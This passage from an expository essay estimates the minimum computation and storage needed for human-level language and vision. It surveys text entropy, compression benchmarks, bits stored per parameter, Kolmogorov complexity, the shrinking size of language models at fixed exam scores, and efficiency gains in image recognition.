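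The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. An identical twin who guessed in the same way could use it to restore every letter, so the entropy of the guess numbers is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. But guess numbers don't measure how confident the guesser was. Suppose the first guess is right 80 percent of the time and the second guess the other 20 percent. If every letter is an 80–20 choice, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. If the guesser is certain of 60 percent of the letters and finds two candidates equally likely for each of the rest, the guess numbers have the same frequencies, but the entropy is only 0.4 bits per letter. Applying this reasoning to all 27 characters, Shannon put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when 100 letters are known. The lower figure is an estimate, because his proof assumed an ideal guesser and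 he had only a small sample from a human one.

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King removed much of the ambiguity by having people bet. At each character, a subject divided a stake among the 27 possibilities, and the amount on the correct one paid 27 to 1. The best long-run strategy is to bet on each character in proportion to its probability, so the growth of the winnings measures how well the subject predicts. If $S_n$ is the factor by which the stake has grown after $n$ characters, the estimate is

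$$\log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

bits per character. Twelve people spent an average of five hours each on 75 characters from the same Jefferson biography. Teahan and Cleary (1996) give their individual results as 1.29 to 1.90 bits, with 1.25 for the group's combined bets. At 1.29 bits, a stake of one dollar would have grown to about $10^{78}$ dollars. Kontoyiannis, in a later note from Stanford, gives Cover and King's overall range as 1.25 to 1.35.

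These are all upper bounds on the entropy, since a better predictor could score lower. Teahan and Cleary's program compressed English to 1.46 bits per character. They doubted that purely character-based methods could improve dramatically, because people use meaning and context that computer models of the time had "no hope of accessing". A character-level neural network later scored 1.31 bits per character on Cover and King's passage, about the same as their best human subject.

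### Wikipedia in 107 megabytes

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how small they can make the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. The size of the decompressor is added to that of the compressed file, since otherwise a contestant could store the text in the decompressor. In March 2026 the top-ranked program was nncp, which uses a transformer that learns from the text as it compresses it. The times below come from different machines, so only large differences between them are informative.

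| Program | Total size | Bits per byte | Time to restore the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 323 MB | 2.58 | 17 seconds |
| glza | 162 MB | 1.29 | 9 seconds |
| cmix | 108 MB | 0.87 | 7 days |
| nncp | 107 MB | 0.86 | 3 days |

The Hutter Prize pays for compressing the same file with less than 10 gigabytes of memory in about 50 hours. According to the prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record at the end of April 2026 was 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with the program fx2-cmix. By August 2026, at least one newer entry, *cmix-obias*, was public.

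The record had fallen by only 5 percent since 2019. This doesn't show that the minimum is near, because the limits on time and memory rule out large networks, and the knowledge stored in a large network would count towards the total size. Compressors that use a pretrained language model without counting its size can reach around 0.7 bits per byte on text newer than the model. None of these figures is directly comparable with Shannon's, because the Wikipedia file contains capitals, punctuation, tables and formatting codes.

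Even an exact value for the entropy of English would hardly constrain computation, because entropy measures how much of a text a good predictor could not foresee, not how much computation the prediction takes. At one bit per character, a program that decompresses a page of 3,000 characters must read at least 3,000 bits, which is no stronger than the trivial bound for reading the page itself.

### A billion bits of memory

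Predicting English at one bit per character takes a lot of knowledge about language and the world, which must be stored somewhere. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people remember. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took tests. He calculated how much they had learned by comparing their scores with what people could guess without having seen the material, then converted that amount into bits.

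The rate was one or two bits per second, well below the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister later estimated for behaviour. At 16 waking hours a day, that would add up to between 1.5 and 3 billion bits over 70 years. After allowing for forgetting, Landauer estimated the total at about $10^9$ bits.

Landauer's estimate happens to equal the storage that Turing guessed would be enough for his imitation game. But it covers only what people can show they have learned, and leaves out whatever the brain needs for seeing, moving or understanding a sentence. Landauer also didn't try to show that a person needs all of those memories for any particular task.

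### Bits per parameter

The size of neural network needed to hold $10^9$ bits depends on how much each parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this by training language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people and checking how much probability the models gave to the correct details. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, and the details other than the name came to about 47.6 bits. For example, an employer chosen at random from 263 carries about 8 bits, and a model has stored all 8 if it is certain of the right employer and none if it can only guess.

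Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the parameters to eight bits after training made almost no difference, but rounding them to four bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

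Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. The information in such a dataset is known exactly. The amount a model has stored is that total minus the bits needed to encode the dataset with the trained model's help. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

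Estimates published in 2026 differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits in a test modelled on Morris and colleagues' but with random labels.

In the most thorough revision, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could perfectly memorise a given number of random facts. For 49,920 facts, the layer needed only 4,617 parameters. Almost all the storage was in the table that gives each name its own list of numbers, and this table grew with the number of names. With the layer and table counted together, the larger networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

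They also found that the result depends heavily on training. When they tuned only two training settings, as some earlier studies had, the layer's number of parameters had to grow faster than the number of facts. When they tuned more settings, it had to grow only as the square of the logarithm of the number of facts. A small network may therefore fail to fit facts because of how it was trained, and the measured capacities show how much storage is enough.

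A lower bound on storage does exist, and it comes from the same kind of counting as Shannon's argument about circuits. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a network must be able to store any assignment of one of $V$ answers to each of $K$ questions. There are $V^K$ assignments. With $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each, the network has at most $2^{bW}$ settings, so

$$W \ge \frac{K \log_2 V}{b}.$$

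Storing $10^9$ bits of arbitrary facts takes at least 125 million eight-bit parameters. Trained networks store that much with about 500 million, so this bound is within a factor of four of practice. The bounds for circuits and matrix multiplication are much further from practice.

The bound is so close because it requires the network to be able to store every possible set of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that no such bound is possible for a fixed dataset, because a network could have the data built into its design and no parameters to train. Real facts also overlap, and in Basareh and colleagues' experiments, networks needed less width when the facts came in mirrored pairs, such as "Anna is Ben's sibling" and "Ben is Anna's sibling".

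### From stored bits to operations

These figures can be converted into an amount of computation, though it may not be a true minimum. At 2 bits per parameter, Landauer's $10^9$ bits would take $5 \times 10^8$ parameters. A dense network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token, so it would perform about $10^9$ FLOP per token. At three or four tokens per second, roughly the speed of speech, this is about 300,000 times less than Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the brain.

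But a network doesn't have to use every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts network, part of each layer is divided into separate blocks, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 blocks per layer, which used 8.8 percent of its parameters for any one token. A dense network stored only 1.3 times as many bits per parameter. Holding $10^9$ bits in the mixture-of-experts network would take $6.5 \times 10^8$ parameters but only about $1.1 \times 10^8$ FLOP per token, about a ninth of what a dense network would need.

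Retrieval reduces the computation much further. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest dataset describes 20 million invented people and contains about $10^9$ bits. A program could store it as an alphabetical list and find any person with 25 comparisons. The list would take less than 200 megabytes, while the dense network takes 500 megabytes even at eight bits per parameter. For separate facts, the method with fewer operations therefore also takes less space, unlike Block's table of conversations, which saves operations but requires an impossible amount of storage.

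A network would still have to understand the question and phrase the answer, but its size wouldn't need to grow with the number of facts on the list, and networks that can do both have been getting smaller. Some of the facts could also be stored outside the machine. People use reference books, and a machine that can search the web needs to store only what it can't look up.

### Why program length has no useful lower bound

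One could try to avoid these details by asking for the shortest program that contains the knowledge in any form. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where $U$ is a fixed programming language. Changing the language changes the result by at most a constant. The Hutter Prize record is an upper bound of this kind for one particular file.

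Most possible files are nearly incompressible. Fewer than one in a thousand can shrink by more than 10 bits, because there are so few short programs. But no program can calculate the complexity $K(x)$ of every string $x$. If a program of 10,000 bits could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, calculate the complexity of each and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. That string would then have a program of little more than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Morris and colleagues note this limit and use estimates from compression instead.

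Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that the same obstacle applies to proofs. A program can search through all the proofs in a formal system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, until it finds a proof that a particular string has complexity above $L$. The program contains the axioms, the rules for checking proofs and the number $L$, which takes only about $\log_2 L$ bits to write down. If $L$ is larger than the length of the whole program and the search succeeds, the program can print the string, which contradicts the proof that no program that short can do so. So unless the system proves falsehoods, the search never succeeds.

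The axioms of set theory and a proof checker fit into a few kilobytes, so nobody can use those axioms to prove that producing the Wikipedia file takes a program of more than a few kilobytes, although it almost certainly takes one of tens of megabytes. The argument also works for a fixed exam with a mechanical marking scheme, because the search program could then try answer sheets until one passed.

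Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out proving lower bounds on operations, however. One could check that no program shorter than $L$ prints a file within a trillion steps by running every such program for a trillion steps. This is infeasible for any interesting $L$, but it is finite, so the statement has a proof if it is true. Without a time limit, some programs would keep running, and nobody could tell whether they would ever print the file.

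In 2006 Shane Legg proved that a program that can learn to predict every computable sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of about $n$ or more. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each bit it predicts. The predictor is always wrong about the resulting sequence, which is barely more complex than the predictor itself, so a predictor much simpler than $n$ fails on some sequence of complexity below $n$. Legg also showed that beyond a moderate $n$, nobody can prove that a specific program can learn to predict all sequences of complexity up to $n$, because the proof would also show that the program is complex, which Chaitin's theorem rules out.

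By Legg's theorem, a program that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $10^9$ bits needs about $10^9$ bits itself. Human-level performance doesn't require this ability, because people fail on far simpler sequences, such as the output of an encryption program that fits on a page. The theorem, like van Rooij and colleagues', therefore doesn't apply to human skills.

### Short programs that run for a long time

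Program length is also a poor guide to running time. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) quotes Charles Bennett's measure, logical depth, as "the running time of the minimal program that computes x". The first trillion binary digits of pi have a short program that runs for a long time, so they are probably deep. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results, and that program only has to print the list, so they are shallow. A very short program for holding a conversation might, like the one for pi, be extremely slow, for example if it first generates the whole of Block's table.

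Finding a short program can take longer than running it. The time needed to search through programs in order of length doubles with every extra bit. Özkural combines this with an estimate that the universe has performed at most $10^{120}$ operations, and concludes that such a search could not be guaranteed to find anything more complex than about 400 bits. He takes this as a reason for machines to learn in steps, using what they have already learned. Landauer's $10^9$ bits are far more than blind search could find, but people acquire them from experience at a bit or two per second.

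Depth is not a lower bound on operations either, because it is the running time of the shortest program, and a longer program may be much faster. For example, a program that already contains the digits of pi can print them without calculating them. In Mahoney's ranking, glza's compressed version of the Wikipedia file is 51 percent larger than nncp's, but restoring the text from it takes about nine seconds instead of nearly three days.

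## How small language models have become at fixed performance

Compression measures how well a program predicts text, but researchers more often compare language models by their exam scores. The size of the smallest model that has reached a given score is the best known upper bound on the size needed for that score, and this bound has fallen a long way since 2022.

MMLU is a common exam of four-option questions on 57 subjects. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*, the smallest model to score above 60 percent in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed that score with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer. The true drop was smaller, because DeepMind's Chinchilla had also passed 60 percent in 2022 with 70 billion parameters, about 18 times as many as Phi-3-mini.

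MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 74 percent on it in May 2024. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, list scores for much smaller models of known size. The table shows the records in these lists, with computation counted as two operations per token for each parameter a model uses.

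| Score | Date | Model | Parameters | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on MMLU | 2022 | Chinchilla | 70 billion | $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| | 2024 | Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | $7.6 \times 10^{9}$ |
| | 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B (on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version) | 1.7 billion | $3.4 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 74% on MMLU-Pro | January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 15 billion | $3.0 \times 10^{10}$ |
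| | April 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31 billion, about 3 billion used per token | $6 \times 10^{9}$ |
| | May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ |
| | Mid-2025 | Qwen3-4B-2507 | 4 billion | $8 \times 10^{9}$ |
| | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-4B (79%) | 4 billion | $8 \times 10^{9}$ |

Qwen3-30B-A3B needs the fewest operations per token of the models at this level because it is a mixture-of-experts network, though it was never the smallest. No smaller model in these lists reached either score in 2026. Qwen's 2-billion-parameter model scored 66.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, and its 0.8-billion-parameter model missed 60 percent on MMLU-Redux by half a point.

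Matching a larger model's score shows little if that score is close to what guessing would get. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, so guessing gets 25 percent on average. In Epoch AI's list, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters and scores 31 percent on this test. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* has about 5,000 times fewer parameters and scores 30.6 percent, a difference of less than one question. The same small model gets 20 percent on MMLU-Pro.

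The number of operations per answer has fallen less than the number per token. All the models in the table that reached 74 percent on MMLU-Pro write out long reasoning before answering, which GPT-4o did not do. When Qwen3-4B-2507 answers directly, it scores 69.6 percent. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, writes about 19,000 tokens per task on the company's overall index. That takes about $10^{14}$ operations, as many as PaLM would need to write 90 tokens.

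### How the savings are made

Developers have several ways to reach a given score with a model that is smaller or needs less computation to run. Some of these methods also reduce training computation, and some work only if a larger model already exists.

| Method | Training computation | Computation per token | Larger model needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | Falls | Falls | Only if it writes the data |
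| Longer training | Rises | Falls | No |
| Distillation | Falls, leaving out the larger model | Falls | Yes |
| Pruning | Falls, leaving out the larger model | Falls | Yes |
| Low-precision numbers | Cheaper operations, if used in training | Cheaper operations | No |
| Sparse networks | Falls | Falls | No |

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) credits Phi-3-mini's performance entirely to its training data, a mixture of heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text. To measure the effect of data more generally, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newest data cut the computation needed for a fixed score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. They point out that most of the newer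 datasets are better selections from the same collection of web pages, so this source of progress is finite.

Training a small model for longer uses more computation once but saves computation every time the model is used. Under the Chinchilla rule, about 20 tokens of text per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of training computation. Phi-3-mini trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, almost 900 per parameter. Liquid AI trained its 350-million-parameter model on 28 trillion, or 80,000 per parameter. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training the Liquid AI model took $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, nearly as much as training Phi-3-mini, which is 11 times larger.

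Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training computation. The 3 percent excludes the computation used to train BERT. The two DeepSeek models in the table learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Their inference computation is a valid upper bound on the minimum, since they run without the larger model. An upper bound for training would have to include the computation used to train the larger model. The same applies to any model trained on synthetic text from a larger one.

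Pruning deletes the parts of a trained network that seem to matter least, usually followed by some retraining. It has worked less well than one might expect. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared several pruned or distilled models with their originals. Only Gemma-2-9B performed better for its size than the model it came from. They suspect that developers trained the others too little after shrinking them.

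Quantization stores the parameters as lower-precision numbers. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the memory a model needs by a factor of four but leaves the number of operations unchanged, so a FLOP count doesn't reflect the saving. If both numbers in a multiplication have 4 bits instead of 16, the schoolbook method needs about a sixteenth as many single-bit operations. Very low precision also reduces how much each parameter can store, which limits the saving.

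Sparse networks skip part of the calculation. Besides mixture-of-experts designs, some networks learn to make most of their intermediate values zero, so the multiplications that use those values can be skipped. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 2.4-billion-parameter model in which 93.5 percent of the intermediate values were zero, and it ran 4.1 times faster than an ordinary network of the same size.

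### Measured rates

Xiao and colleagues proposed what they call the densing law. They first trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve that predicts a model's loss (its prediction error on the correct answers) from its size. With the help of larger models, they fitted another curve from loss to exam score. Together the curves give a function $f$ from size to score, and inverting it gives the size a reference model would need to reach any score $S$. The capability density of a model with $N$ parameters is

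$$\rho = \frac{f^{-1}(S)}{N}.$$

A density of 3 means that a model performs as well as a reference model three times its size. Among 29 open models, the highest density rose from below 0.1 for Meta's Llama-1 in February 2023 to about 3 for Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B in 2024. It doubled about every 3.3 months, or every 3.5 months according to the version of the study published in 2025. The team that made these estimates also developed MiniCPM-3-4B and used that model's training data for the reference models.

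Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and estimated that the training computation needed for a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. With updated data, the 95 percent interval for this annual reduction runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, tracked the best known upper bounds directly. For each of a dozen scores on Artificial Analysis's index, he listed the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them, and fitted a line to their computation over time. Computation fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average, but individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Rohin Shah objected that a method with such scattered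 results is unreliable. He added that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and that reasoning models move some of the computation from training to inference. Scher's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Ho's best guess in his review was 10-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Prices also reflect cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition, so only part of that fall comes from using fewer operations.

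Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro, the lag was eight months. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B, which can run on a MacBook after quantization, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of multi-step computer tasks. GPT-5 at medium effort, released eight months earlier, scored 46.

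### Gains that grow with scale

A threefold improvement each year compounds to a factor of about 22,000 over the period that Ho and colleagues studied. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They removed modern features from a small transformer and measured how much more training computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most features reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. When they included other researchers' estimates for inventions they had not tested, the combined factor was still less than 100.

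Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, and the transformers' advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold within the range they tested. Extrapolating this trend to the amounts of computation used for training in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. The Chinchilla rule, which also matters more at large scale, contributes a factor of 3.7, and inventions that help equally at every scale contribute 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic, since it covers some five orders of magnitude of computation.

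If this is right, a developer with a small budget has gained far less from better algorithms than the headline rates suggest. The rates also depend on which model is used as the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, with no improvement from year to year.

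Patel and Han also ran small experiments, but they found a 12-fold gain from data alone, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had allowed for at most a factor of three. Part of the difference may arise because Patel and Han measured exam performance, which a developer can improve by choosing data that help with exams, while Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for slow progress at small scale. Researchers' budgets were growing, which may have led them to methods that favour large budgets. If so, the lack of gains for small models is due to where researchers looked, and equally good methods for small models may still be undiscovered.

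### What the exams leave out

A program can pass a fixed exam without a language model by storing the answers. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and recording which of ten options is right takes at most 3.3 bits, so the whole answer key fits into 5 kilobytes. With a small index for finding the right entry, the program could score 100 percent with almost no computation. This is a lookup table like Block's, but easy to build. Nobody would call that human-level performance, but a model that saw the questions in training can also rely partly on stored answers. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that exam-like material in training data makes their density estimates inaccurate, and that some developers over-optimise for benchmarks.

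Even without leaked questions, newer models have trained on much more material that resembles exams. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, guesses that the older Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. He doesn't think that skill is worth having, but if he is right, part of the measured gain comes from giving up abilities that nobody tests.

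Recall of rare facts is the clearest example of an ability that has not improved much at a fixed model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, whose questions range from common knowledge to the founding years of little-known institutions, found no significant improvement over time among 100 open models after accounting for size. If the densing law had applied to these facts, scores would have risen about ten times as fast as they did. Between Qwen3-4B-2507 and Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on Artificial Analysis's factual test went from 12.7 to 12.8 percent, while the MMLU-Pro scores that Qwen lists rose from 74 to 79.

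*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* concludes that better training can fit skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but that arbitrary facts still take up space. This agrees with the measured limits on how many bits each parameter can store. The constraint is on storage more than operations, however, since in mixture-of-experts models the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number used per token.

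Other weaknesses don't show up in average scores. MiniCPM5-2B matches the estimated score of Qwen3.5 9B on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but it has half the factual accuracy and completes 9 percent of a set of command-line tasks, compared with 29 percent for the larger model. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scores 11.9 percent on GPQA when it reasons before answering. Random guessing would score higher, so the model probably often fails to give a usable answer.

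### Signs of a plateau

GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro, 74 percent, offers a rough check on the densing law. From January to mid-2025, the smallest model at that level shrank from 15 billion parameters to 4 billion, almost exactly as the law predicts. Had the trend continued, a model with about 0.8 billion parameters would have matched GPT-4o by March 2026, but the one Qwen released at that size scored 42 percent. The law's prediction for December 2026 is about 140 million parameters. The fall in size seems to have slowed at this level, though Xiao and colleagues fitted the law to other exams, and a smaller model that scores 74 percent may exist outside the two lists.

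Liquid AI's 350-million-parameter model shows a similar pattern. Between two versions of the same size, Liquid AI increased the training text from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens and added reinforcement learning. The score on MMLU-Pro, which consists of exam questions, rose only from 19.3 to 20.0, while the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 65 to 77.

Neither plateau is a lower bound, because each shows only what a few teams achieved with the designs and data they had. A proof would have to cover every other way of using the same number of parameters. Progress may also stall because developers lose interest in an old target once a 4-billion-parameter model runs comfortably on a phone. A failure to shrink a model can come from poor training, as it did in Basareh and colleagues' memorisation experiments.

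A plateau doesn't predict the next few years well either. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of small refinements separated by rare design changes, so the period before the next change would look like a plateau. The standard growth rate for computing the Fourier transform stayed the same for sixty years, then fell in autumn 2026.

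## Image recognition, from the retina to small networks

Researchers began estimating how much computation vision needs before they did so for language. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it better than most of the brain, and robot vision programs already did a similar job.

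A human retina has about 100 million neurons, but it sends its results to the brain along only about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images per second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

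instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him $10^{14}$ instructions per second for the whole brain. The scaling is the weaker step. In the 1980s he had scaled the same retina figure by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got $10^{13}$, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

The retina figure comes from programs that worked, so it is an upper bound on the computation needed to detect edges. Nobody had shown that 50 instructions per edge, or even five, would be too few. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) wrote that his brain estimate assumes a program that imitates the brain at the scale of edge detectors, with a few hundred thousand calculations per second replacing a few hundred neurons. Imitating each neuron separately would take more computation, perhaps a lot more, while programs that imitate larger parts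 of the brain as single units would take less but be harder to find. He thought that humanlike intelligence might even be possible on the computers of 2000, but that the most efficient program might need far more computation than they could provide.

It is also unclear whether $10^9$ instructions per second would reproduce everything the retina does. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith notes that some neural networks that predict the activity of retinal neurons need a lot of computation. But a machine that only has to name the objects in a picture doesn't need to reproduce the signals in the optic nerve.

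### Matching AlexNet

In 2012, the neural network AlexNet made ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a standard test. The test usually has 1,000 categories, and an answer often counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a copy of AlexNet that scored 79.1 percent by this measure, then calculated how much computation later networks needed to reach the same score. In the table, a step is one multiplication and the addition that follows it.

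| Network | Year | Passes through the training images | Steps per image when running | Steps to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 770 million | $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2 billion | $6.1 \times 10^{16}$ |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 570 million | $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 140 million | $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 140 million | $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ |
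| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 390 million | $6.0 \times 10^{15}$ |

Training computation fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Most of the reduction came from faster learning. EfficientNet-b0 needs half as many steps per image as AlexNet and 1/22 as many passes through the images. GoogLeNet needs more steps than AlexNet to run on each image, but it took less than a quarter of the computation to train.

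The network that took the least computation to train did not take the least to run. A smaller version of ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times fewer steps per image, or about 43 million. A third design, SqueezeNet, had the fewest parameters. AlexNet has 60 million, according to *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and the 2016 paper on SqueezeNet reports the same accuracy with 50 times fewer, in a file of less than half a megabyte. But one version of SqueezeNet takes 360 million steps per image, about eight times as many as the small ShuffleNet. All these records date from 2019 or earlier, so today's may be lower.

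At ten images per second, the small ShuffleNet performs about $4 \times 10^8$ steps per second, less than half of what Moravec allowed for the retina alone. Classifying objects takes much less detail than the eye supplies, so the network can use images of only about 50,000 pixels, while Moravec's retina reports on a million points. This more than offsets the network's greater computation per pixel, about 850 steps compared with Moravec's 100 instructions per point.

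The 44-fold figure depends on how Hernandez and Brown measured it. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent after 62 passes, and the improvement would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Changing how the learning rate fell during training often made the later networks look two to four times more efficient. Developers had also tuned those networks for their best final score, so tuning them for AlexNet's score would probably reduce the computation further.

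Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results and estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months reduces the computation about 650-fold. Halving every 4 months would reduce it about 2-million-fold, and halving every 25 months about 10-fold.

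Part of the difference from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months comes from the choice of target accuracy. Old designs can match AlexNet's accuracy with moderate computation, but they might need almost unlimited computation to reach much higher accuracy, so new designs look far better by comparison there. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time is 7.7 months for networks whose first guess is right 60 percent of the time and less than one month for those at 88 percent. They add that Hernandez and Brown ran AlexNet with modern software, which may have hidden some of the progress.

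AlexNet was also less accurate than people. A 2015 network called ResNet-50 scored 92.9 percent. The number of steps per image needed to reach that score fell from 3.9 billion to 390 million in three and a half years.

### The law of robustness

These records don't show how far the computation could still fall. The nearest thing to a proved minimum for vision is a theorem about networks whose answers don't change abruptly. Changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice can change the answers of many image classifiers, a weakness that people mostly lack. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a network that fits its training data without this weakness must have many more parameters than one that merely fits the data.

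They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each consisting of $d$ numbers, and a network with $p$ parameters. The labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the network's average squared error on the training examples is below $\sigma^2$ by a margin $\epsilon$. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

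$$L \ge \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters are generally enough to fit $n$ examples, just as $n$ unknowns are enough to solve $n$ equations. But if each input has $d$ numbers, a network with only $n$ parameters must have a Lipschitz constant on the order of $\sqrt{d}$, or 100 when $d = 10{,}000$. Keeping the constant near 1 takes on the order of $nd$ parameters.

The proof counts functions, much as Shannon counted circuits. Suppose each label is +1 or −1 at random, and consider one smooth function chosen independently of the data. In high dimensions, such a function has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. It can't often be close to +1 and also often be close to −1, so one of those two events has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Roughly half of the labels are of each kind, so the function fits all $n$ examples with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.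 A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, again leaving out logarithms. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that $n(d+1)$ parameters are enough when the examples are well separated. The program is a lookup table that stores every example with its label. It gives that label for inputs very close to the example, and its output fades smoothly to zero further away.

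### Assumptions and extensions

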